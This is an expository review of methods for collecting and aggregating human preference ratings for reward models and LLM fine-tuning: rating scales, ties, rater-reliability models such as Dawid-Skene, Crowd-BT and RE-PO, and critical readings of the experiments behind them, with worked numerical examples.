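To test the idea, Liu and colleagues took a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs and used a large reward model to estimate the probability that one response was better than the other. They drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from these probabilities and trained two small reward models on each kind of label. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a public test of reward models.

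| Training labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| The probability itself | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

On RewardBench, going from two levels to three added about 3.5 points for both models. Going from three to five added 0.8 for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On held-out pairs, the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The labels came from a sampling procedure that made them unbiased, not from human graders, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether human grades would work as well.

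Liu and colleagues also varied the proportion of ties among 32,768 training pairs. With 25% ties instead of none, accuracy on held-out pairs rose by about one point for both models. On RewardBench, mixes with 25% to 75% ties changed accuracy by −1.2 to +1.7 points, with no clear pattern. Training only on ties failed, because a model can fit them by giving every response the same score.

The ties had a much clearer effect on confidence. Without them, the log loss was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 a model would score by always predicting 0.5. The models usually picked the right response but were far too overconfident. With 25% ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60. Each tie in this experiment replaced a clear preference, but a developer who discards ties has already paid for them, so the practical case for keeping them is stronger than these results suggest.

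### Tests with human grades

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses on five-point scales. They then fine-tuned seven language models on each of three versions of the toxicity ratings. The first kept all five points. The second had three points, merging "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". The third had two points, because it also dropped the neutral ratings. On a toxicity measure from 0 to 1, the models improved by 0.242 with five points, 0.225 with three and 0.198 with two.

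More than half of the gap between the five-point and two-point scales therefore appeared when Ali and colleagues dropped the neutral ratings, which also left less training data. Strength of opinion accounts for at most 0.017. The method of combining ratings mattered more than the scale, since replacing individual ratings with a majority vote cut the improvement from 0.242 to 0.158. All three versions came from the same five-point answers, so they did not test how people respond when they see fewer options. They compared the scales only on toxicity, which GPT-4o-mini scored.

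A reward model can also learn what the grades mean from the data. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, place a series of thresholds along the difference in reward between two responses and fit them together with the reward model:

P(grade at or below k) = σ(threshold for k − (r(A) − r(B)))

If the threshold above "slightly better" is 1.5 and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the probability of "slightly better" or any lower grade is σ(1.5 − 1) = σ(0.5), or about 0.62. This method doesn't require assigning "slightly better" a value such as 0.75 in advance.

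Afsharrad and colleagues trained on two datasets of human ratings with seven grades, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. Their best version beat all three simpler ways of using grades in 7 of the 12 combinations of dataset, base model and benchmark. That is a modest advantage, especially as they used a single random seed. In the one comparison with a plain Bradley-Terry model, which ignores preference strength, using grades cut errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. This is the most direct evidence here that human grades improve a reward model, but it covers only one base model and one dataset.

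The fitted model predicted the exact grade for only 30% of 448 test items, but came within one grade for 73%. Neighbouring grades are evidently hard to tell apart even when the overall ordering is useful. When Afsharrad and colleagues shifted between 25% and 100% of the training labels by one grade, the average RewardBench score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. But all raters share one set of thresholds, so the method cannot correct for one rater being cautious and another enthusiastic. Separate thresholds for each rater could correct for this if the developer had kept the rater identifiers.

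### Evidence against finer feedback

*Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied fine-grained feedback for image generation, where "fine-grained" means more questions about each image, not more points on the rating scale. It compared reward models trained on one overall score with models that first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as brightness and how well the image matched the prompt. The overall scores were averages of human ratings from 1 to 4, while AI models supplied the attribute scores.

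The models trained on overall scores predicted held-out human ratings better and at a lower estimated cost. But when people compared images chosen by the two kinds of model, they preferred each kind about 25% of the time and were unsure the other half of the time. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues defined a good image by a fixed rule with three attributes. Models trained on those three attributes beat the one trained on overall verdicts, while models trained on the wrong attributes did much worse.

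The paper's cost estimate assumed that rating each attribute costs as much as rating overall quality. In its own human evaluation, eight attribute questions took 186 seconds and the overall question took 53, so rating the attributes actually cost about 3.5 times as much, not eight times. Correcting the estimate would not change the ranking, because the attribute models were less accurate even with the same number of images. The result is a good reason to check that extra questions are relevant, but it is weak evidence against a five-point scale.

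A more direct objection to finer scales is that they create arbitrary distinctions. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for video, warns that a rater may have no good reason to choose 3 over 4 for a borderline case, but it reports no experiment on this question. It cites agreement of about 89% for yes-or-no checklists, though agreement is high partly because raters have fewer options. Two people clicking at random would agree half the time on a two-point scale and a fifth of the time on a five-point scale.

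Whether raters score items or compare them may matter more than the number of points on the scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), fifteen experts scored 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of them, with ties allowed. Agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for the comparisons and 0.697 for the scores. The advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgments. This fits the expectation that comparing items removes many differences in how raters use a scale.

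The best scale for raters may not be the best for the later stages of training. In *CoRPO* (2025), a language model trained with a four-level reward scored 0.56 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.37 when the reward ranged from 0 to 10. The experiment did not compare scales for human raters, and a developer can group detailed ratings into fewer levels before using them as rewards.

### What to collect and how to pilot it

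For comparing two responses, a five-point scale with a tie in the middle is a reasonable starting point. Kagrecha and colleagues also lean towards five points, although eleven gave slightly better results, because five-point scales are simpler and more familiar. A developer who plans only to average votes gains less from the extra grades, but can still use them in a loss that accounts for strength of preference.

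The developer should store every raw score with a stable rater identifier, the date, the order of the responses and the exact wording of the scale. Storage costs almost nothing compared with the ratings. With the raw scores, anyone can later merge five grades into two, drop ties or count ties as half votes, which is impossible if the dataset contains only majority verdicts.

The developer can test the scale in a pilot before spending most of the budget. The pilot could split the raters at random, give each half a different scale for the same items, and repeat 15 to 20 of the items for each rater a few days later. If raters often change their ratings by a whole step the second time, the scale may be too fine. If the developer has kept rater identifiers, the repeats also show whether the problem is the scale or a few inconsistent raters.

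Agreement rates are a poor way to choose between scales, because they favour the one with fewer options. A better method is to measure how accurately a few raters' scores predict which response other people choose, and to compare the scales at equal cost. If the finer scale takes 20% longer per rating, the same budget buys only 83% as many ratings, so the finer scale has to reduce the number needed by at least 17% to be worth using.

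## Weighting raters without reference answers

A network can learn how much weight to give each rater if it has a reference panel's scores as a training target. Many developers have only the ratings themselves, but they can still estimate which raters are reliable, because raters who are often right tend to agree with each other.

Suppose three raters make independent errors, and each is right with some fixed probability p, whichever response is better. Let a = 2p − 1, so that a perfect rater has a = 1 and someone who flips a coin has a = 0. For any two raters,

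2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = a₁a₂

If the three pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of items, then a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.32 and a₂a₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8 and the first rater is right 90% of the time. The same calculation, which doesn't require the correct answer to any item, gives 80% and 70% for the others.

Three agreement rates are just enough to find three accuracies, so they can't also be used to check whether the errors are independent. The rates would also be the same if the raters were wrong, rather than right, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) address this ambiguity in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* by starting from the majority vote. They argue that the flipped solution is likely only when more than half of the labels are wrong, and that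 such data would be useless anyway.

### The Dawid-Skene model

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their model assumes that every item has one correct answer, and it describes each rater by a table of confusion rates. With two possible answers, the table comes down to two numbers:

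s = probability that the rater says A when A is correct

t = probability that the rater says B when B is correct

A single accuracy figure would hide some habits. For example, a rater who favours whichever response comes first has a high s and a low t.

Dawid and Skene fit the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), a method they call "slow but sure". EM alternates between estimating the correct answers and refitting the confusion rates.

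1. Guess the correct answer to each item, usually by majority vote. *SkillAggregation* describes a variant that instead starts from random accuracies between 0.5 and 1.
2. Calculate each rater's s and t by comparing the rater's labels with the guesses.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that A is correct for each item.
4. Recalculate s and t, counting each item partly as an A and partly as a B according to its probability. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

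Step 3 applies Bayes' rule. The odds that A is correct start at the ratio of A items to B items. Each rater who says A multiplies the odds by s / (1 − t), and each rater who says B multiplies them by (1 − s) / t.

Suppose three raters label 20 items. The majority chooses A for ten items and B for the other ten, so the odds of A start at 1. Measured against the majority, rater 1 has s = 0.9 and t = 0.9. Raters 2 and 3 both have s = 0.9 but t = 0.6, because they often say A when the majority says B. An A from rater 1 multiplies the odds by 9, while an A from either of the others multiplies them by 2.25. A B from rater 1 divides the odds by 9, and a B from either of the others divides them by 6.

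| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Items | Majority | Probability that A is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 7 | A | 0.98 |
| A | A | B | 1 | A | 0.77 |
| A | B | A | 1 | A | 0.77 |
| B | A | A | 1 | A | 0.36 |
| B | B | B | 1 | B | 0.00 |
| B | B | A | 4 | B | 0.04 |
| B | A | B | 4 | B | 0.04 |
| A | B | B | 1 | B | 0.20 |

The model overturns the majority vote only in the fourth row, where two A votes from raters who choose A too readily are weaker evidence than one B vote from a careful rater. Refitting the rates raises rater 1's s to 0.93 and lowers rater 1's t to 0.87, while raters 2 and 3 move to s = 0.88 and t = 0.55. In the next round, the probability of A in the fourth row drops to 0.22.

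The same procedure works for graded scores, but a five-point scale needs 20 free confusion rates per rater instead of two. The model also ignores the order of the scores, so it has to learn separately that a rater's +1 is closer to +2 than to −2.

### When weighting pays

How much a developer can gain from weighting raters depends on how they differ. Suppose three raters score items on a numerical scale, and each score is the true value plus an error. The table shows the error variance of the combined score when the weights add up to 1.

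| Raters' errors | Plain average | Best weighting | One rater dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, with variances 1, 1 and 9 | 1.22 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| All variances 1, two raters correlated at 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the best weights are 0.47, 0.47 and 0.05. They cut the variance by more than 60%, but dropping the noisy rater achieves 96% of that reduction. In the second row, the developer would drop one of the correlated pair, but even the best weights reduce the variance by only 7%. Weighting therefore helps most when some raters are much noisier than others, and in that case a developer may only need to find and remove the noisy ones.

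Votes are harder to improve by weighting, because a weight matters only if it changes the verdict. If errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and A and B are correct equally often, the best weight for a rater with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). Raters with accuracies of 80%, 70% and 70% get weights of 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. The best rater can't outvote the other two, so the weighted verdict is always the majority verdict. With accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the best rater decides every item, and accuracy rises from 79% with a majority vote to 90%.

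Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out when majority vote is already the best possible rule. If all raters have the same error rate e, below one half and equal in both directions, nothing beats majority vote as long as

e < share of items for which A is correct < 1 − e

Randomising which response appears as A brings that share close to one half, and the condition then holds for nearly any group of equally reliable raters who do better than chance. Learned weights can improve the verdicts on such comparisons only if the raters differ in reliability, have a directional bias or make related errors.

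### Predicting each rater from the others

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that raters' errors are independent given the correct answer. In their 2024 paper on adaptive crowdsourcing, Kagrecha and colleagues designed predict-each-worker for raters whose errors may be related. It estimates the average answer of an unlimited population of raters, so it does not need to assume that each item has a correct answer.

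The developer fits one model per rater, which predicts that rater's score from everybody else's. Each model provides two numbers. The residual variance is the average squared error of its predictions. The total effect is how far the prediction moves when all the other raters raise their scores by one point. The rater's weight is then

weight = v × (1 − total effect) / residual variance

where v is the variance of the true values across items. In the example with two correlated raters, and with v = 1, the numbers are as follows.

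| Rater | Total effect | Residual variance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correlated with 2) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 2 (correlated with 1) | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 3 (independent) | 0.53 | 1.47 | 0.32 |

Raters 1 and 2 are the easiest to predict, which would normally suggest skill, but each is predictable mainly from the other's ratings. Their total effects are therefore close to 1, and their weights are small. The weights are proportional to the best weights for this example.

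Kagrecha and colleagues prove that the formula always gives the best possible weights when the errors are normally distributed and the prediction models are exact. They also prove that, as the raters score more items, the method's estimates approach those it would be possible to make knowing exactly how all the errors were related.

In simulations with 10, 20 and 30 raters, predict-each-worker beat averaging at every dataset size. It matched an EM method on the largest datasets, where every rater had scored at least 10,000 items, but EM did somewhat better on smaller ones. Kagrecha and colleagues prefer predict-each-worker because it can use neural networks, which could consider the prompt or the rater's background. However, they tested only linear models on simulated data that fitted their assumptions, so they have not shown that this gives it an advantage over EM.

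The formula's assumption that every rater's score is the true value plus an unrelated error is risky for paid annotation, because it is false for someone who clicks at random. Suppose two honest raters have error variances of 1, and a third person's scores are pure noise with a variance of 2. The honest raters' scores don't help to predict the third person's, so the third person's total effect is zero and their weight is 1/2, while the honest raters get only 1/3 each. The expected squared error is 0.83, compared with 0.56 for the plain average and 0.33 if the developer drops the third person and reweights the other two.

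Kagrecha and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with wrong assumptions did worse than averaging, and they expect neural networks to reduce this risk. Neural networks would not help here, because the faulty assumption is in the weight formula, not the prediction models. Before using the method, a developer would need to remove raters whose scores are unrelated to everyone else's.

### Spectral weighting in Crowd-PrefRL

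*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) was an early attempt to bring this kind of weighting into preference-based training. It uses a spectral method from Parisi and colleagues (2014). The developer codes each vote as +1 for A or −1 for B and calculates the covariance between every pair of raters. If errors are independent, the covariance of two raters is proportional to a₁a₂, the same product that can be estimated from their agreement rate. The lead eigenvector of the covariance matrix is the set of numbers whose products best reproduce these covariances. With many raters, these numbers are roughly proportional to the raters' values of a, so the method uses them as weights. It picks A if the weighted sum of the votes is positive and B if it is negative.

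Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 raters who compared clips of a simulated walking robot. The raters' error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. Spectral weighting made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds. Most improvements were between 0 and 4 percentage points, and they were larger when the raters' error rates varied more.

They then trained robots on labels from two of the 15-person crowds. In the crowd where weighting reduced label errors by about 4 points, robots trained on the weighted labels did better in all three tasks than those trained on majority votes. In the other crowd, where the two methods had similar error rates, the robots' performance was also more similar. The results are encouraging, but the raters were simulated, they were judging movement, and every rater had to label every pair.

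### Benchmarks against majority vote

Human labels on questions with known answers are a tougher test. *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2017) is the standard early comparison and covers 17 methods and five datasets. The table shows accuracy on the four datasets with fixed answer choices.

| Task | Ratings per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two listings show the same product? | 3 | 89.66% | 93.66% |
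| Is a tweet positive about a company? | 20 | 93.31% | 96.00% |
| How relevant is a document? | 4.9 | 54.19% | 61.30% |
| How adult is a website's content? | 8.4 | 36.04% | 36.05% |

No method was best on all these tasks, but Dawid-Skene and two of its extensions were generally the strongest. Separate confusion rates help in cases like the product task, where raters miss many true matches because confirming a match means checking every feature, while one difference is enough to prove that two products are not the same. Randomising the order of two responses removes this kind of asymmetry, apart from any habit of favouring one position, so the gains on preference data could be smaller.

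In the fifth dataset, people scored emotions in text from −100 to 100, and the plain mean beat every method that weighted raters. Its typical error was 17.8 points, against 19.0 for the best weighted method. This is only one dataset with 38 raters, but it suggests that weighting raters can make combined graded scores less accurate.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a few known answers help. They had each worker answer 20 questions with known answers before the tweet task, and used the results to set the workers' initial reliabilities. Dawid-Skene's accuracy went from 96.0% to 95.9%. With 20 ratings per item, agreement between workers was apparently already enough to identify the reliable ones.

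Wullschleger and colleagues ran a newer comparison on six datasets and also trained classifiers on the resulting labels. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. "Vote shares" means training on the proportion of raters who chose each answer instead of on a single label.

| Dataset | Labels: majority | Labels: Dawid-Skene | Classifier: majority | Classifier: vote shares | Classifier: Dawid-Skene |
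|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike animals | 0.812 | 0.843 | 0.798 | 0.790 | 0.819 |
| Music genres | 0.694 | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.663 | 0.677 |
| Film reviews | 0.889 | 0.915 | 0.688 | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| Textual entailment | 0.917 | 0.929 | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.680 |
| CIFAR10H images | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.885 | 0.909 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR10N images | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.914 | 0.921 | 0.905 |

Dawid-Skene produced clearly better labels than majority vote on the first three datasets and slightly worse ones on CIFAR10N. With ten classes, the model has to estimate 90 confusion rates for each of CIFAR10N's 747 raters, but each image has only three ratings and many raters labelled few images.

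Better labels did not reliably produce better classifiers. Training on vote shares beat training on Dawid-Skene labels on four of the six datasets, although the difference on textual entailment is well within the noise. On CIFAR10H, vote shares even beat the correct labels, which scored 0.889, presumably because split votes show which images are ambiguous. Reward models in effect already train on vote shares, so vote shares are a more relevant baseline for them than the majority verdict. Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune each method's settings, and doing so could change the ranking.

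They also tested models that give each item a difficulty as well as giving each rater an ability:

P(rater is correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Versions of this model that also included confusion rates were the most stable across datasets, but their lead over the best alternatives was small. Zheng and colleagues had also found little benefit from modelling difficulty. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some raters' labels on the animal dataset with random ones, the advantage over majority vote grew as more raters were made random. This fits the variance example, in which weighting helped most when one rater was very noisy.

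Purificato and colleagues report far worse results for Dawid-Skene, including accuracies of 0.50 on film reviews and 0.10 on music genres, the same as guessing. Wullschleger and colleagues obtained 0.92 and 0.77 on what appear to be the same collections of ratings, so the low scores are more likely due to an error in the setup, such as mismatched class labels, than to a failure of the method.

### When agreement misleads

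Methods that infer reliability from agreement can mistake a shared bias for skill. But if errors are independent, the variance of the difference between two raters' scores is the sum of their error variances. Three raters with error variances of 1, 1 and 9 have pairwise differences with variances of 2, 10 and 10, and a developer can use these to identify the noisy rater.

For the raters with equal variances and one correlated pair, the differences have variances of 0.4, 2 and 2. A developer who assumes independence would estimate error variances of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.8. The third rater again looks nine times as noisy as the others and gets a weight of 0.05. But this rater is as accurate as the other two and doesn't share their errors. The resulting score has an error variance of 0.81, much worse than the 0.51 from plain averaging. Two raters who like long answers could have this effect on reward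 data.

AI judges are a real example, since models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree* (2026) tested aggregation methods on answers from groups of AI agents. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, Dawid-Skene scored 0.500 and majority vote 0.624. Only methods that corrected for related errors beat majority vote, scoring 0.713 to 0.751. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, no method beat majority vote, and Dawid-Skene was again significantly worse. Human raters are probably less alike than these agents, but people who share a culture or follow the same guidelines will also share some errors.

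The opposite mistake is to treat a coherent minority as unreliable. Suppose 30% of raters disagree with the rest on half of the items. They match the majority only as often as raters who flip coins, so their votes get almost no weight. If they disagree on more than half of the items, their weights become negative, and their votes for A count as evidence for B. This may be acceptable when there is one correct answer, but it is a serious error for a developer who wants to know what share of the population prefers each response. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that their ability scores could be unfair to raters with valid minority views.

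A developer can use this weakness to find minorities. Chhan and colleagues simulated 110 raters who wanted a robot to run forward and 40 who wanted it to jump. The raters' spectral weights formed two clusters, separated at about zero. When the researchers aggregated each cluster separately, the majority's labels matched its goal perfectly and the minority's matched its own about 99% of the time. Once the robot had learned to do both, the groups no longer disagreed and the clusters disappeared. The simulated groups had only two clearly different goals, so real groups would be harder to separate.

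Raters who learn that agreement increases their influence or pay may also start giving the answers they expect from others instead of their own. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid this incentive by scoring raters against preferences that customers later reveal. After each round, they reduce a rater's weight in proportion to the average squared difference between the rater's stated probabilities and those preferences. Under their assumptions, honest reporting gives each rater the most influence over time. Their simulations used synthetic preferences, and the method needs customers' later preferences, which a developer with only the ratings does not have.

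## Estimating rater reliability while the language model is trained

Dawid-Skene and similar methods compare raters on the items they share, so they have little data to use when most items have a single rating, which seems to be normal for preference data. Another option is to compare each rater with a model that predicts preferences. If the model has learned from thousands of other items that people prefer answers that address the question, a rater who keeps choosing evasive answers looks unreliable even if nobody else rated the same items.

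### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, developed this idea for ranking documents. Their method, Crowd-BT, gives each document a score and each rater a reliability η, the probability that the rater agrees with the true preference. If p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A is truly better than B, then

P(rater chooses A) = ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)

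The rater can choose A by being right when A is better or by being wrong when B is better. At η = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. At η = 0.5, it gives 0.5 whatever the scores are, so the rater's labels have no effect on the ranking. When η is below 0.5, Crowd-BT treats the rater's choice as evidence that the other option is better.

Raters don't need to label the same pairs, because their comparisons of different pairs all inform the same set of object scores. If one rater compares A with B, and others compare A with C and C with B, the others' answers help to predict the first rater's. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters who gave 4,000 labels on pairs drawn from 100 objects. With one label per pair, Crowd-BT ordered 95.5% of pairs correctly, compared with 84.9% for the plain Bradley-Terry model, and its reliability estimates correlated at 0.96 with the true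 values. With ten labels on each of 400 pairs, accuracy fell to 89.3% for Crowd-BT and 80.3% for Bradley-Terry.

The improvement was much smaller with real people. Each of 624 raters made at most 40 judgments about which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT raised accuracy from 68.2% to 69.8%, while taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores lowered it to 66.9%. Most of these raters were good at the task, so there was little rater error to correct.

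In a simulation where the average rater was right only a third of the time, Crowd-BT ordered 10.9% of pairs correctly. It initially treated every rater as reliable, which led it to nearly the reverse of the true ranking. When Chen and colleagues instead set each rater's starting reliability from five pairs with known answers, accuracy rose to 89.7%.

In the simulation with one label per pair, each object appeared in about 80 comparisons. A response in a preference dataset often appears in only one, so its score would depend almost entirely on a single rater. A language model can make up for the missing comparisons by generalising from similar prompts.

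### RE-PO step by step

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, applied Crowd-BT's formula to language-model training. Their method works with several training losses, but the simplest case is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO in effect scores a response by

β × log(its probability under the current model / its probability under the starting model)

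where β is a constant. The difference between two responses' scores gives a Bradley-Terry probability. Let p be the probability that the response the rater chose is truly better, according to the current model. Training repeats three steps for each batch of labels.

1. Estimate whether each label is correct. Either the chosen response is better and the rater was right, or it is worse and the rater was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the label is correct is

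   w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

2. Adjust the language model to reduce the loss

   −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

   This is the usual binary log loss, with w as the preference signal where ordinary DPO would use 1.

3. Move each rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch.

Steps 1 and 3 follow the logic of EM, in which a rater's new reliability is the average w over all their labels. Cao and colleagues use the gradual update because recalculating every w after each change to the model would take a lot of computation. If a batch contains one label from a rater, the moving average is only about as precise as a plain average of 19 labels, however many labels the rater has given.

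Suppose the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.3. If the rater's reliability is 0.9, then w = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79. If it is 0.6, then w = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. The loss changes the difference in scores in proportion to w − p, so the rater's reliability strongly affects how much the model learns from the label.

| Rater's reliability | w when p = 0.3 | Push towards the rater's choice (w − p) |
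|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

With DPO, training turns towards the response the rater rejected only if the rater's reliability is below 0.5, although Cao and colleagues describe a very low w as having this effect. For any rater who does better than chance, w is higher than p, so even a suspicious label moves the model slightly towards the rater's choice.

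RE-PO also discounts labels that are improbable under the model, whoever gave them. With η = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the push is 0.07, compared with 0.99 in ordinary DPO. In one example, a prompt asked only for the number of a topic category. The preferred response gave the right number and then invented and answered many other questions, while the rejected one gave the same number with a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a probability of about 0.04 that this label was correct. This discounting needs no information about raters, because it works even if everyone has the same η.

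### What produced the gains

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on the MultiPref dataset and estimated a separate reliability for each of its 227 raters. They measured the results with AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers. The length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers, rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

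These gains are respectable, but they don't show that knowing who gave each label helped. The main experiments used preference pairs built from the prompts of UltraFeedback, a large dataset of AI feedback. Those pairs had no rater identifiers, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from a single rater, and the gains were still at least as large on average.

| Training data | Reliabilities estimated | Model | DPO | With RE-PO | Gain |
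|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts | 1 | Mistral-7B | 28.5 | 35.5 | 7.0 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 1 | Llama-3-8B | 40.8 | 44.1 | 3.3 |
| MultiPref | 227 | Mistral-7B | 28.8 | 31.8 | 3.0 |
| MultiPref | 227 | Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 41.1 | 4.4 |

The 7-point gain must come entirely from discounting implausible labels, since there was only one reliability to estimate. Training on MultiPref with one shared reliability and comparing the result with the 227 separate ones would isolate the value of rater identities, but Cao and colleagues report no such run in the paper or its appendices. They show that the learned reliabilities on MultiPref cluster near 1, with a tail of much lower values. So some raters disagree with the model more than others, but this doesn't show that weighting them differently improves the model.

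Label smoothing, a simpler method than RE-PO, also limits the damage from wrong labels. It replaces every preference signal of 1 with a slightly lower fixed value. On the UltraFeedback pairs, RE-PO had a higher length-controlled win rate than label smoothing in six of eight combinations of model and training loss. Label smoothing had the higher rate with two variants of DPO, SimPO on Llama-3-8B (48.1 against 46.9) and CPO on Mistral-7B (28.5 against 27.6). Cao and colleagues did not test label smoothing on MultiPref.

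RE-PO also changes the underlying loss in some of the eight combinations. IPO, another variant, normally uses a squared error, but RE-PO converts each loss into a probability, which for IPO produces a logistic loss much like DPO's. Some of the gains with IPO, which reach 4.7 points, could therefore come from the new loss.

The 7-point gain also depends heavily on the settings. It came with a starting reliability of 0.9. Starting at 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 gave win rates between 30.9 and 31.4, still better than ordinary DPO's 28.5 but less than half the improvement. The speed of the reliability updates mattered about as much. Cao and colleagues compared these settings on the same benchmark as their main results, so if they also chose the settings on that benchmark, 7 points is probably an overestimate. Such a narrow peak could also be partly chance, since the win rates have no error bars.

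Using an AI judge is a further weakness because the judge may share biases with the language model, such as favoring a particular style. RE-PO gives less weight to raters who disagree with the language model, so it would discount people who dislike that style. This would raise the win rate without making the answers better for people. Gains on MultiPref were similar with a second AI judge (4.1 and 2.7 points), which makes a bias specific to one judge less likely but doesn't rule out a bias common to both. Predicting the choices of people whose ratings were not used in training would be a better test.

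### Why the model has to be right already

Cao and colleagues prove that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes unlimited data, a language model that already gives the correct p for every item, and some items where p differs from 0.5. In practice, the model's p is not yet correct, which is why the developer is training it.

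This condition is hard to avoid. Crowd-BT's formula can be rewritten as

P(rater chooses A) = ½ + (2η − 1)(p − ½)

A rater with a reliability of 0.75 chooses A with probability 0.7 on an item with p = 0.9, and so does a perfect rater on an item with p = 0.7. A developer therefore cannot distinguish careless ratings of a clear-cut item from careful ratings of a closer one using the labels alone. With several raters, the developer can learn from the labels who is more reliable, but not how reliable anyone is in absolute terms. This is a serious problem if the developer wants the population share, because the labels don't settle whether 70% or 90% of people prefer A.

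A wrong model can also make correct raters look unreliable. Suppose the model gives padded responses a 0.8 probability of being better, while a careful rater always chooses the shorter response, so each of the rater's labels has p = 0.2. If the model doesn't change and the rater's estimated reliability starts at 0.9, successive full updates lower the estimate to 0.69, 0.36 and 0.12. Once it is below 0.5, training pushes the model away from the rater's correct choices. A rater who always picks the longer response rises from 0.9 to 0.97 and then 0.99. If the model is wrong on only half of the careful rater's items and equally confident but right on the rest, the rater's estimated reliability settles at 0.5, and their labels stop having any effect. Raters in a minority who sincerely prefer short answers would be marked down in the same way.

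The model also changes during real training, so enough labels from careful raters could correct it before their estimated reliability falls far. Cao and colleagues, who started from models that already had reasonable preferences, say they did not see this failure. In a controlled test, they added different amounts of noise to copies of a dataset and treated GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. However, this was an easy case because the noise was unrelated to the model's biases, whereas the careful rater in the example disagrees with the model because of such a bias.

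The method can also overestimate a rater's reliability, because the language model learns from the same labels that it helps to judge. If it memorises a wrong label, p rises towards 1 and so does w, so the rater looks more reliable. This may be one reason so many of the estimates on MultiPref ended up close to 1. Judging each rater with a model trained only on other people's labels would avoid the problem but take far more computing power.

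### Estimating reliability before training

A developer can avoid relying on the model's judgment by estimating the raters' reliability first. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RGPO, which requires several ratings per item. RGPO fits a Dawid-Skene model with three possible answers (A is better, B is better, or a tie), drops the items whose most probable answer is a tie, and trains on the rest.

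RGPO also gives each item a weight. It calculates the share of votes for each response, counting reliable raters more, and then

s = 1 − entropy of the two shares, and weight = ½(tanh(s) + 1)

The entropy is 1 bit for an even split and 0 for a unanimous vote. With four equally reliable raters, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote gets 0.59 and a 2–2 vote gets 0.50. Contested items therefore keep more than half the influence of unanimous ones. In one example, four raters split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm. A plain vote would have dropped the item as a tie, but RGPO selected response A based on the raters' estimated reliabilities.

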